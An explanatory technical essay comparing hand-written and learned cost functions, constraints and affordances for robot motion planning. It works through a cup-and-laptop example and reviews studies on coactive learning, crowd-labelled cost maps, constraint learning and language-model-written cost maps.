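# Robot preferences and constraints: written code compared with learned cost functions

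## How costs, constraints and affordances steer a robot

A robot that plans its own motion nearly always has several ways to do the same job. An arm can carry a cup across a table by a short path or a long one, quickly or slowly, high above the clutter or just clear of it. To choose among them, the robot needs a specification, which is a full statement of what it should prefer and what it must not do. An engineer can write the specification as code, with rules, limits and scoring functions, and language models can now write such code too. The alternative is to learn the specification by fitting numbers to how people correct the robot, compare its motions or demonstrate their own.

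The usual argument for learning is that nobody can list everything people want from a robot before knowing where it will work. It comes from Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. For example, people want a glass of water kept upright and away from electronics, and heavy groceries moved around fragile ones rather than over them. The argument for code is that anyone can read it and see what the robot will and won't trade away, at least while the file is short. Most systems combine the two. A kitchen arm may, in one motion, follow its maker's speed limit, its owner's learned preference about distance and a language model's list of dangerous objects.

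### The planning formula

A trajectory is the sequence of positions and speeds that a robot plans or carries out. *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* (2018) represents it as a list of waypoints, each of which gives the position of every joint. For an arm with seven joints and twenty waypoints that makes a table of 140 numbers. The planner, the program that searches for a trajectory, looks for the table with the lowest cost among all those that meet the constraints:

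$$\min_{\xi}\; C(\xi)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\phi_k(\xi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g_j(\xi)\le 0,\quad h_i(\xi)=0$$

- $\xi$ is the trajectory.
- $C(\xi)$ is its cost, a single number that the planner tries to make as low as possible.
- $\phi_k(\xi)$ is a feature, a measured property of the trajectory such as its length or its distance from a person. There are $K$ of them.
- $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$, which sets how much it counts against the others.
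- $g_j(\xi)\le 0$ is a hard constraint in the form of a limit. If $g$ is 5 cm minus the arm's smallest distance from the table, the condition holds whenever the arm keeps at least 5 cm clear.
- $h_i(\xi)=0$ is a hard constraint in the form of an equality, for instance that the last waypoint coincides with the target.

Every accepted trajectory has to meet the hard constraints, even if breaking them would lower its cost, but the planner can trade the terms within the cost against each other. In *Efficient Trajectory Optimization for Robot Motion Planning* (2018), the cost has two terms, the duration of the motion and a weight μ times a measure of jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). With μ at zero, the planner returns the fastest motion the arm can make, and a larger μ gives slower, smoother motions. *Efficient Generation of Motion Plans from Attribute-Based Natural Language Instructions*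 (2017) describes how the planner compromises the term for the hand's speed in favour of the other terms when the speed term has a low weight.

A weight has meaning only relative to the other weights and the units of its feature. Doubling all the weights doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost, but measuring length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the length term by a hundred. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) avoid the problem of units by scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. They also write the formula as a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed, so their robot maximises it instead of minimising it. In their example, a robot arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet and learns its weights from the pushes of a person sitting nearby.

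Planners search in different ways. Some start from a rough guess and improve it step by step, while Jain and colleagues' planner samples a set of trajectories and ranks them by score. In model predictive control (MPC), the robot plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again from wherever it ends up. Reinforcement learning does the search in advance. A program uses trial and error, usually in simulation, to find a policy, which is a rule for acting that earns a high reward. If a weight changes, an MPC planner uses the new value at its next step, but a policy generally needs more training.

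### The cup, the laptop and the chair

Take an arm that has to carry a full cup past an open laptop. The direct path is 1.0 m long, and 0.3 m of it runs above the laptop. A detour of 1.4 m never passes above it. The cost has two features:

cost = length + w × metres over the laptop

The direct path costs 1.0 + 0.3w and the detour costs 1.4. The detour costs less when 0.3w exceeds 0.4, or when w is above about 1.33. An engineer might pick w = 2 to leave some margin. The direct path then costs 1.6, so the robot moves the cup along the detour.

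Now somebody moves a chair, and going around it lengthens the detour to 2.2 m. The direct path still has a cost of 1.6, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop. The planner would choose the detour only if w exceeded 4 (the extra 1.2 m divided by 0.3 m). The cameras captured the scene correctly, and the planner found the true minimum. But with a weight of 2, the planner accepts at most 0.6 m of extra travel to avoid 0.3 m of travel above the laptop, a limit that did not affect the choice of path in the first layout. This is a specification error, which comes from a wrong cost, constraint or parameter rather than from wrong perception or a wrong model of how the arm moves.

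A hard constraint would require the metres over the laptop to equal zero. The two forms compare as follows.

| Layout | Penalty, w = 2 | Penalty, w = 5 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour of 1.4 m | Detour (1.4 against 1.6) | Detour (1.4 against 2.5) | Detour |
| Chair moved, detour of 2.2 m | Over the laptop (1.6 against 2.2) | Detour (2.2 against 2.5) | Detour |
| No detour possible | Over the laptop | Over the laptop | No plan |

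Raising the weight only lengthens the detour the arm will accept before it crosses the laptop. At w = 5, it crosses when the detour exceeds 2.5 m. Because the penalty is charged by the metre, small violations also add little to the total cost. At the same weight, clipping one centimetre of the laptop's corner adds 0.05, so the arm will do it to save six centimetres of travel. A hard constraint avoids both problems, but in the last row it leaves the robot with no permitted trajectory. An arm carrying a cup of water can safely stop and ask, but an arm holding a hot pan over somebody's hand can't. Whoever writes a hard constraint therefore also has to specify what the robot does when no trajectory satisfies it. One reasonable test for choosing between the two forms is whether anyone can name a gain that would justify breaking the rule. If someone can, a penalty is more suitable, and its weight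 should reflect that gain.

A weighted sum can miss a compromise between two paths, however carefully someone tunes the weights. Suppose there is a third path, 1.3 m long with 0.1 m over the laptop. No value of w selects it, because it beats the direct path only when w is above 1.5 and the detour only when w is below 1. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) replaces the sum with the largest single weighted term, plus a multiple of the plain sum. If that multiple is close to zero, the third path wins for any w between about 4.3 and 14. The change adds little computation in planners that work with continuous motions, where it amounts to a few extra constraints, but more in planners that search a graph of possible moves. A weight of 5 copied from one formula to the other would make the arm behave differently, which is easy to overlook when a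 settings file lists only the weights.

### Constraints in name and constraints in form

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, implemented the cup-and-laptop rule as a hard constraint on a real arm. Cameras build a three-dimensional map of the scene and label each object. The system then queries a language model, GPT-4o, about one object and one spatial relation at a time, for example whether it is unsafe for the gripper to be above the laptop while holding a cup of water. If the answer is yes, ordinary code extends the laptop's outline upward past the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed shape around the extended outline. A function h is positive outside that shape and zero on its surface.

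The arm in this set-up follows a person's joystick-style commands or a learned policy, and a safety filter corrects those commands 45 times a second. The filter limits how fast h can fall and, within that limit, picks the joint speeds closest to the command. The limit shrinks to zero at the surface, so the hand slows as it approaches and stops before it enters. The limit is stricter where the language model has specified caution. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues cut it from h² to a quarter of h².

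The tilt rule starts as a hard limit on the cup's angle, but the working system uses a penalty instead, because a hard limit too often risked leaving the filter with no solution. The penalty's weight is zero for a dry sponge and positive for a cup of water. With this penalty, the hand's median turning speed was about 75% lower for the cup than for the sponge. The filter treats the space above the laptop as a hard limit, but keeping the cup level is only a preference, so the filter could in principle tilt the cup next to the laptop if the other terms outweighed the penalty.

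In a scene with a laptop and books, the arm carrying water broke at least one constraint in 59% of time steps without any filter, in 42% with a filter for collisions and the arm's own limits only, and in none with the full version. That zero counts only violations of the constraints that the language model had listed. Brunke and colleagues tested the model's listing on more than 50 constraints with known answers. Asking about one relation at a time found 99% of the constraints that belonged on the list, but only 60% of those the model listed belonged there. Asking for the whole list at once did much worse, at 78% and 29%. The errors were therefore mostly needless prohibitions. When constraints are hard, each needless prohibition removes some trajectories and makes the outcome in the bottom row of the table more likely. On the robot, the system repeats each question about a spatial relation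 and takes a majority vote.

The word "constraint" in a paper doesn't reliably indicate a hard constraint. *Hierarchical Trajectory Planning of Floating-Base Multi-Link Robot for Maneuvering in Confined Environments* (2026) lists collision avoidance among its constraints but enforces it by penalising the total violation over time. *RLSS* (2023), a planner for teams of robots, uses hard constraints for safety and weighted terms for energy use and preferred distance. Its guarantee holds if the optimisation succeeds for every robot and all of them plan in sync. A hard constraint limits which trajectories a planner accepts, but it doesn't specify what the robot does when the planner accepts none.

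### Who produced it, and what form it has

Who or what produced a specification is a separate question from what form it has, though people often pair "written" with "hard" and "learned" with "soft". The source can be an engineer, a language model, or a fit to data, and the form can be a constraint, a penalty, a map, or a neural network. Almost any pairing of source and form exists. Brunke and colleagues have a language model choose which hard constraints apply, while engineers wrote the geometry that defines "above". The 2017 planner for natural-language instructions derives the weights of an ordinary sum from a sentence. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) receives a sentence such as "avoid the" followed by an object's name, and works from camera images without the objects' exact positions.

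*Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) deliberately separates choosing actions from checking them in a robot that pours drinks. The language model can only request actions in a fixed format, without naming positions or paths, and the arm moves only if the request passes reach and collision checks written in code. A bad request can't disable the collision check, though it can still make the robot pour water into the wrong cup.

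Even a learned cost usually has a written part. Jain and colleagues fit the weights to feedback but designed the features themselves, and a robot whose only feature is path length cannot learn about laptops from any number of corrections. Conversely, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a reward written by an engineer as evidence about what people want, alongside demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and spoken instructions. On this account, an engineer who types w = 2 gives evidence about what she wants around laptops in the layouts she had in mind, but little evidence about what she wants around chairs.

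*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code that states how to act from code that states a goal or constraint for a planner to work with. In a script that lifts the cup, moves it left and lowers it, the preferences are only implicit in the route. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text or code, so it can write a constraint or a cost. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot actions, and it has no separate cost function where anyone could add a term for laptops. Li and colleagues report one comparison on tasks with obstacles, in which a system with explicit safety constraints left the obstacles undisturbed in 91.9% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for the VLA π0.5. They attribute the difference to the structure around the model rather than to code-writing itself.

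### Two meanings of affordance

An affordance is an action that an object or place allows a robot or person to take, such as pulling a handle. In robot planning, the word refers to two different quantities.

In the first sense, an affordance is a map of where to act. The planner divides the space around the robot into small cells and scores each one, with good scores near the drawer handle and bad scores near the vase. The path follows the cells with good scores. Li and colleagues describe programs from 2023 and 2024, written by language models, that compose such three-dimensional maps for a motion planner. The map then serves as a feature in the planning formula.

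In the second sense, an affordance is the estimated probability that a skill will succeed if the robot tries it now. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to a kitchen robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, using a method they called SayCan. SayCan multiplies each skill's affordance by a language model's estimate of how useful the skill would be for the instruction, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. If someone asks for an apple while the robot is in an empty corridor, "pick up the apple" has a high usefulness but an affordance close to zero, so the robot goes looking for an apple first.

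An affordance is learned if new data would change it, and fixed if somebody would have to edit the code. SayCan mixes the two.

| Skill | Affordance | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | (v − 0.2) / 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1 | v learned in simulated practice; 0.2 and 0.5 (the value at which the affordance reaches 1) set by hand |
| Go to | Based on distance, on a scale of 0 to 100 m | Written formula |
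| Put down | 1.0 | Fixed |
| Finish | 0.1 | Fixed |
| Use a drawer | Possible whenever the robot is next to it | Written rule |

The learned entry, v, comes from practice runs that earn a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average approximates a probability, but it needed the two hand-set numbers to behave like one. The "go to" formula has an apparent misprint, since its numerator and denominator are the same. If it should read (100 − d) / 100, where d is the distance in metres, a counter five metres away scores 0.95, and distance hardly matters inside a kitchen. The 1.0 for putting things down is a deliberate shortcut, because Ahn and colleagues found that the language model already places picking a thing up before putting it down. The 0.1 for finishing lets the robot stop when no other skill looks feasible.

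The drawer rule did less well. In the drawer tests, the robot chose the right sequence of skills every time but completed the task in only 33% of attempts, mostly because it didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. Standing next to a drawer was weak evidence that this robot could use it. An estimate learned from the robot's own failed attempts should have been lower, but in these tasks a lower estimate would only have led the robot not to try.

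## Learning a trajectory cost from human corrections

Someone who sees a robot arm about to carry a full cup over a laptop can usually point to a better path, even without knowing what cost weight would produce it. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) uses this ability in a method called coactive learning. The user gives the robot a trajectory slightly better than the one it proposed, which need not be the best possible. A full demonstration is much harder to give, because on an arm with seven joints the user has to get every joint right at every moment. The 2013 experiments covered grocery checkout on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. In 2016, Jain and colleagues added household chores on the PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels.

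### What one correction does

The robot proposes the highest-scoring trajectory among those its planner has sampled, where the score is a reward rather than a cost. The user watches the proposal in a simulator and either accepts it or supplies something better. She can go down the robot's ranking and tap the first trajectory that is better than the top one. On Baxter, she can also grip the wrist, which makes the arm feel light, and move a single waypoint by hand. The PR2 has no such mode, so its users drag the waypoint on a screen.

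The robot then changes its weights:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \phi(\text{improved path}) - \phi(\text{proposed path})$$

Here φ is the list of a path's features and w is the list of their weights. A feature's weight increases if the improved path has more of that feature and decreases if it has less.

In the cup example, the features are path length and metres travelled over the laptop. The direct path has features (1.0, 0.3) and the detour has (1.4, 0), so each correction from the direct path to the detour adds (0.4, −0.3) to the weights. Suppose the robot starts with weights (−1, 0), which penalize length but give no penalty for passing over the laptop.

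| Corrections so far | Weights | Score of direct path | Score of detour | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −1.40 | Direct |
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.3) | −0.69 | −0.84 | Direct |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.6) | −0.38 | −0.28 | Detour |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.9) | −0.07 | 0.28 | Detour |

The last row is a problem because a positive weight on length makes the robot pick the longer of two otherwise equal paths. With this layout the robot never reaches that row. After two corrections it proposes the detour itself, and the user accepts it, so there is no difference left to add.

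That protection only covers the layout in which the user gave the corrections. If the chair is moved and the detour grows to 2.2 m, the weights (−0.2, −0.6) give −0.38 for the direct path and −0.44 for the detour, so the robot moves over the laptop again. The user reasonably corrects it again, which adds (1.2, −0.3) to the weights. The new weights, (1.0, −0.9), strongly favour long paths. The robot can only choose among the trajectories that its planner has sampled, which limits how long its path can be, but somebody will have to correct it back towards shorter paths on the next job.

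Making each correction count for a tenth as much would keep the weight on length negative in both layouts, but the user would have to correct the robot 17 times before it took the first detour. An engineer could also forbid a positive weight on length, which would add a written rule to the learned cost. The published algorithm does neither. It starts every weight at zero and adds the full difference after each correction, so it relies on varied corrections to learn which feature mattered.

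### The features

Jain and colleagues used many more than two features. One group of features describes how the carried object relates to the objects around it. Each object has yes-or-no labels such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. At each waypoint, the program picks out the objects that are close to the carried object or underneath it. For each one, it records the distance in three directions and whether the object lies directly below. Each weight belongs to a pair of labels, such as "liquid carried near electronic", so a correction about a laptop can also apply to a phone.

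A correction can also generalize too far. In the paper's example, a laptop counts as both fragile and electronic, and a glass table counts as fragile. When a person corrects the robot to keep a cup of water away from the laptop, the weight for liquid near fragile things changes by the same amount as the weight for liquid near electronics, so the robot also becomes less likely to hold water over the glass table. Only a further correction, in a scene with fragile things but no electronics, would separate the two weights.

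Another 75 features describe the motion as a whole:

- 27 give the positions of the elbow and wrist relative to the shoulder, which lets the robot learn to avoid contorted postures.
- 28 measure how far the carried object tilts and how much it shakes, split into slow and fast movement.
- 20 track its distance from nearby surfaces, the table and the goal.

Most of these features have separate versions for the beginning, middle and end of the path, since people may want the robot to take more care near the goal than on the way there. In the experiments, the robot was assumed to know every object and its labels already, so they did not test the effect of mistakes in recognising objects such as a laptop.

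### The regret guarantee

Regret is the gap, in the user's own hidden score, between the best trajectory and the one that the robot proposed. Jain and colleagues prove a limit on the average regret over T rounds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[s^*(y_t^*)-s^*(y_t)\big]\;\le\;\frac{2C\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t$$

- $s^*$ is the user's true score, $y_t^*$ the best trajectory in round t and $y_t$ the robot's proposal.
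- $w^*$ is the list of weights behind the true score, and C is an upper limit on the size of any path's feature list.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that a correction achieves.
- $\xi_t$ is the amount by which the correction in round t falls short of that share.

Suppose the user's true weights are (−1, −2). The direct path scores −1.6 and the detour −1.4. If she offers the compromise from the earlier cup example, 1.3 m long with 0.1 m over the laptop, it scores −1.5. That is half of the possible improvement, so α is 0.5. Halving α doubles the first term, and the robot needs four times as many rounds to reduce it to the same value.

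The proof compares two rates of growth. Each correction favours a path that the current weights scored no higher than the proposal, which keeps the size of the weights below 2C√T. Each true improvement also moves the weights further in the direction of w\*. If the improvements stayed constant in size, this movement would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed what the √T bound allows, so the average improvement has to shrink. Dividing that average by α converts it into regret. A second version of the proof requires the corrections to be better only on average.

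The main assumption is that the user's true score is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If it isn't, or if she is consistently biased, the ξ terms don't fade and the upper limit on average regret never approaches zero. Because the guarantee only covers an average, a single trajectory late in training could still be very bad. The guarantee is also loose. In the cup example with weights (−1, −2) and perfect corrections, it takes 980 rounds to guarantee an average regret of 0.2, which is what the robot would have if it took the direct path every time. I would read the guarantee as evidence that weak corrections are enough in principle, and use the experiments to judge how many a person has to give.

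### Results on the robots

The tests used 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks. Experts rated 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5, and the learning program had no access to these ratings. The table gives the rating of each planner's top-ranked trajectory as a share of the best rating available, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

| Planner | Checkout (Baxter) | Household (PR2) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
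| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as the best possible path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third row shows how much it matters to treat corrections as improvements rather than ideals. The learner in that row treats each corrected path as the best one, so its examples contradict each other when a later correction improves on an earlier one.

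The comparison with hand-coded preferences is harder to interpret. The coded planner had some rules, such as keeping a glass upright, but none against moving heavy objects over fragile ones, which Jain and colleagues found difficult to specify. On checkout tasks with a knife near a person, it scored 0.33, against 0.31 for plain collision avoidance, so it probably had no useful rule about knives. On checkout tasks where the surrounding objects mattered most, it scored 0.77, against 0.90 for coactive learning. A more complete set of rules might have narrowed the gap. The experiment shows that learning from corrections beat a short list of rules, but not that it would beat code in general.

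The 2013 paper also tested each group of features alone on the checkout tasks. The features for the carried object's tilt and shaking scored highest, at 0.86, and the pairs of object labels scored 0.76. A robot with only the label pairs can learn to keep eggs close to the table, as Jain and colleagues point out, but it may still jerk them along the way.

Training on similar tasks gave the robot a better start on a new one, though the advantage disappeared with enough feedback. A model trained on the experts' ratings also started ahead, but coactive learning overtook it after about five corrections.

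Five people then trained Baxter themselves on ten tasks each. Each task took an average of about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. They stopped when they were satisfied, and rated their own results 3.8 out of 5. Two of the five rated trajectories that other people had trained higher than their own. With so few users this could easily be noise, but it doesn't suggest that everybody needs a personal cost function for grocery checkout. The household study had only two users, both already familiar with the software.

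### PlanIt and the view of the television

Five minutes per task is manageable for one owner but adds up across a hundred rooms. *PlanIt* (Jain, Das and colleagues, 2014) used less demanding feedback from people on the internet, who watched short videos of a simulated PR2 driving through bedrooms and living rooms and marked stretches of each video as good, neutral or bad. The collection covers 2,500 trajectories in 122 rooms.

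PlanIt learns a map of where a robot gets in the way of each human activity. The map is needed because knowing that a television is "watchable" doesn't keep a robot out of the space between the set and the viewer. For watching, the cost at a point is the product of three curves. One depends on the point's direction from the person, another on its direction from the television, and the third on how far along the line between them it lies. For activities such as sitting or working, where the person and object are close together, the cost depends on the point's direction and distance from the person. An engineer chose the shapes of these curves, and PlanIt learns their 30 parameters from the labels.

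A "bad" label doesn't identify which activity the robot disturbed. If three people are watching one television, it could be any one of theirs. The fitting program starts with a guess at the curves and estimates the probability that each activity explains each bad stretch. It then refits the curves using those probabilities and repeats the two steps.

The resulting maps are easy to check by eye. When someone is watching television, the cost is highest right in front of the viewer and falls off quickly towards the set. When two people are talking, it is symmetric and narrower, so a robot may pass close by as long as it doesn't cut between them. People at work don't want a robot passing behind them. In a test on a real PR2, the shortest path blocked a person's view of a football match, and with the learned map the robot took a different path.

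Jain and colleagues then took pairs of trajectories in which people had rated one higher than the other, and counted how often each cost function ranked the lower-rated one first.

| Cost function | Bedrooms | Living rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Keep as far from objects as possible | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Cost rises steeply close to objects | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Count of interruptions, by hand-written rules | 0.30 | 0.23 |
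| Coactive learning | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| PlanIt, same kind of room in training | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| PlanIt, other kind of room in training | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The paper concludes that learning costs from the crowd works better than designing them by hand. The results clearly support this for the two distance rules, which barely beat chance. The support is weaker for the hand-written interruption rules, which did slightly better in bedrooms than PlanIt trained on bedrooms. The standard errors are around 0.04, so the two are level there. Most of the gain seems to come from describing the room in terms of what people are doing, which both the interruption rules and the learned maps do. Learning then improves results in living rooms and saves an expert from having to set 30 numbers. The comparison with coactive learning is not quite equal, because that method trained on fewer rooms.

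A cost map can also depend on a sentence from the user, as in later work by Sharma and colleagues.

### Hand-designed features against a neural network

In both methods so far, an engineer decides what the robot can measure. A neural network can in principle learn what to measure from the raw trajectory. *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style* compares hand-chosen measurements with learned ones on an unusual preference, whether an arm moves in a happy, sad or hesitant way while doing an ordinary job.

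The engineered features came from motion-capture recordings of an actress. She dipped her head and kept her arms in when acting sad, and extended them when acting happy. The corresponding features for the robot arm were the hand's average distance from the base, its average height and its angle from the vertical. The hesitant style also had nine features for the speed of each step. The neural network instead received the joint positions at each waypoint and the one before it, the resulting positions of the arm, and the waypoint's number.

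Both versions learned from comparisons. A person saw two trajectories and picked the one that looked, say, sadder. The learning program assumes that people choose the trajectory with the lower cost more often, with the probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{-C(A)}}{e^{-C(A)}+e^{-C(B)}}$$

and adjusts the cost until the choices that the person made become likely. At equal costs the probability is one half, and at a difference of 2 it is about 88%. Training took 16 comparisons each for happy and sad, and 15 for hesitant. That is very little for a neural network, so each comparison also went into its training several times over, with both trajectories turned by the same angle around the robot's base.

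In one study, 60 people rated the motions for happiness, sadness and hesitation on a seven-point scale. In another, 30 people ranked motions by style. Both learned costs clearly beat a neutral motion, and neither study found a significant difference between the linear and neural costs. A difference appeared only when the 60 raters had to choose one motion as the happiest, saddest or most hesitant. They preferred the linear cost for happy and sad and the neural cost for hesitant. The paper doesn't report a significance test for these choices, so the neural cost's advantage for hesitant motion is suggestive at best.

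The reason isn't obvious either. The neural cost made the arm start slowly and speed up, while the linear cost made it slow down near the goal. But the linear cost could also have produced a slow start, because it had a separate weight for the speed of every step. With 12 weights and 15 comparisons, training may have produced a different form of hesitation.

Regardless of ratings, the linear cost has the practical advantage that anyone can read its weights. For "happy" they are 0.03 for distance from the base, −0.79 for height and 0.38 for the angle. The robot therefore raises its hand and avoids dipping it, but it hasn't learned to reach outward as the actress did, which would require a clearly negative weight on distance. To find the same gap in the neural network, someone would have to generate motions and look at them.

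### Corrections about something the robot doesn't measure

A robot that measures only path length can't learn about laptops, and corrections can make its behavior worse. Suppose its weight on length starts at −1 and rises by 0.4 each time the user corrects the path to the detour. The robot chooses the direct path as long as the weight is negative, so she keeps correcting it, and the third correction takes the weight to +0.2. This time, she could not have accepted any of the robot's earlier proposals. The robot now takes the long way round on every table, whether or not there is a laptop on it.

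*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this on a real arm with simulated users. The arm had to reach a goal while staying close to a table, avoiding the space above a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. With every relevant feature available, coactive learning did as well as a neural reward model on the table and laptop tasks, and better on the cup task. When Mehta and Losey removed the feature for the laptop or the cup, the neural model did better. Coactive learning had only the distance to the goal left, so it treated every correction as information about the goal. On the table task, the difference was not statistically significant.

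The program automatically generates the comparisons used to train the neural model. It makes copies of the person's trajectory, bends them slightly at random, and trains the network to score the original above the copies. It also trains the network to score a correction above the stretch of motion it replaced. In a separate simulation, two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings together gave better results than six inputs of any one kind. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, probably because each correction responds to what the robot is currently getting wrong.

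A third method in the comparison keeps the linear cost but lets the user teach a missing feature with ten short demonstrations of that feature alone. It performed better than the neural model on the laptop and cup tasks when all the features were known, but worse when one was missing.

The neural model reduces this limit but doesn't remove it. It needs no feature called "metres over the laptop", but something in its input must depend on where the laptop is. It is also at a disadvantage when the engineer's features happen to be right, because it must learn from the same 20 inputs what is already built into the linear cost. All of these users were simulated and knew the true reward exactly, unlike real people.

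### Forbidden or merely costly

Even with the right feature, a user's detours set only a lower limit on its weight. When she sends the cup along the 1.4 m detour, she shows that her weight for the laptop is above 1.33. If she still prefers the detour at 2.2 m, the weight is above 4. Weights of 5 and 500 and an absolute ban would all fit these corrections. She could rule out the ban by sending the cup over the laptop once, but no number of detours can establish it.

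Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, prefer hard constraints for safety-critical planning and learn them from demonstrations. Their method assumes that the demonstrator was minimising a cost of a known type, such as path length, and that no small change to the path would have lowered that cost without breaking a constraint. If the path bends where the cost alone would have kept it straight, a constraint must have ruled out the straight path.

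Usually many obstacles could explain the same bend in a path. The method marks a point as forbidden only if every constraint that fits the demonstrations forbids it, and as safe only if every such constraint allows it. Chou and colleagues prove that these labels are always correct if the assumption about the demonstrations holds and the engineer has chosen the right family of shapes for the constraint. But many points get no label. In one of their examples, two paths curve around a box, but a line with no thickness would explain the curves equally well, so the method marks nothing as forbidden.

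Uncertainty about the cost can have the same effect. Chou and colleagues tested their method on a scene where it normally recovers the obstacle exactly, but allowed the two weights on path length to be negative. The method learned nothing, because the demonstrations could also have come from a person trying to make the path as long as possible in a room with no obstacle. With 20 cost parameters, all positive, it recovered the obstacle in full. So the number of unknowns in the cost mattered less than whether any version of the cost could explain the detour without an obstacle.

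If the possible costs include a penalty for passing over laptops, the detour no longer implies a constraint. In the paper's bartending example, a robot arm learns from five demonstrations in virtual reality how far to stay from a customer, along with the edges of the bar and the permitted tilt of the glass. It learns the customer's personal space as a hard limit because Chou and colleagues gave it that form. The demonstrations determined the size of the box around the customer, but they couldn't have shown whether people would accept a brief reach across its corner to get their drink sooner. If it matters whether an action is forbidden or only penalized, somebody has to ask the user or write it down.

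### A learned score for humanoid motion

*HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of comparison at a much larger scale. It trains a reward model on about 12,000 pairs of motions by simulated humanoid robots. In each pair, two control programs try to copy the same recording of a human performer. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics watched the two motions side by side in clips of about five seconds. They checked for falls and unfinished motions first, then compared jitter, sliding feet, consistency of movement and naturalness, in that order.

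The network receives 539 numbers for every frame and produces one reward for the clip. Training uses the formula from the study of happy and sad motions, with rewards in place of costs. If the researchers judged two clips similar, training brings their rewards closer together. The final result, HumanScore, runs from 0 to 100.

HumanScore measures how the robot moves, which completion rate leaves out and average joint-angle error largely misses. On motions such as handling objects, the control program TWIST2 had an average joint-angle error of 0.111 radians, compared with 0.128 for another program, SONIC. Yet SONIC's HumanScore was almost twice as high, at 54.6 against 28.3. On rolling, kneeling and getting up from the floor, Humanoid-GPT completed 33% of the motions and SONIC only 20%, but SONIC had a slightly higher HumanScore.

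The score reflects the judgement of six specialists, who may mind a sliding foot more than the owner of a household robot would. What the network can learn from them is also limited by its inputs, which describe the reference motion and the robot's own state, controls, contacts and movement. A humanoid that carried a full cup over a laptop would therefore probably score well if it moved smoothly, kept its balance and followed its reference motion.

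## Cost maps written by a language model against a learned cost map

A language model can write the code that fills in a cost map, the grid of scored cells that guides a planner, and a neural network can learn to produce such a map from examples. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested both on the same simulated tasks. The written maps did better on familiar instructions, and the learned map failed completely on new kinds of instruction. The two systems also differed in how much they had been exposed to beforehand, so it is less clear how much of this result came from writing the maps rather than learning them.

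### From an instruction to a path

Take the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase". VoxPoser first uses GPT-4 to split it into steps, such as grasping the handle and pulling the drawer open. For each step, GPT-4 writes Python code that builds the maps, guided by 5 to 20 worked examples for each kind of map. The code for the vase might look like this, using functions that Huang and colleagues provide:

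```python
vase = detect("vase")[0]
avoid = get_empty_avoidance_map()
set_voxel_by_radius(avoid, vase["position"], radius_cm=15, value=1)
```

The first line calls an object detector, which draws a box around the vase in the camera image. A second vision model trims the box to the vase's outline, a third tracks the outline from frame to frame, and depth cameras turn it into points in space. The second line creates a 100 × 100 × 100 grid of zeros. The third line writes a 1 into every cell within 15 cm of the vase. Similar code builds an attraction map with a high value at the drawer handle. Fixed routines then smooth both maps, so that attraction changes gradually with distance from the handle and avoidance fades gradually at the edge of the region around the vase.

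The planner normalizes the two maps and combines them with weights that never change:

cost of a cell = −2 × attraction + 1 × avoidance

The paper calls this the negative of the weighted sum, which is correct only if avoidance values enter the sum as negative numbers. The planner then searches greedily for a series of collision-free hand positions with low cost.

Suppose that attraction has a weight of 2 and avoidance a weight of 1, and that attraction falls evenly from 1 at the handle to 0 at a distance of one metre. One possible next position is 50 cm from the handle but near the vase, with an avoidance of 0.8, so its cost is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2. Another is 55 cm from the handle with an avoidance of 0.1, so its cost is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The planner picks the second because its cost is lower. Here, a full unit of avoidance cancels out 50 cm of progress towards the handle. If attraction faded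 over two metres instead, it would cancel out one metre, even with the same weights.

Normalizing also limits what a user can express. If it rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which is the usual meaning, the values GPT-4 writes matter only relative to each other, for example when the vase should count for more than a cushion. If the vase is the only object to avoid, writing 100 around it has the same effect as writing 1. A user who adds "whatever you do, don't touch it" might then get a wider avoided region but not a higher peak penalty.

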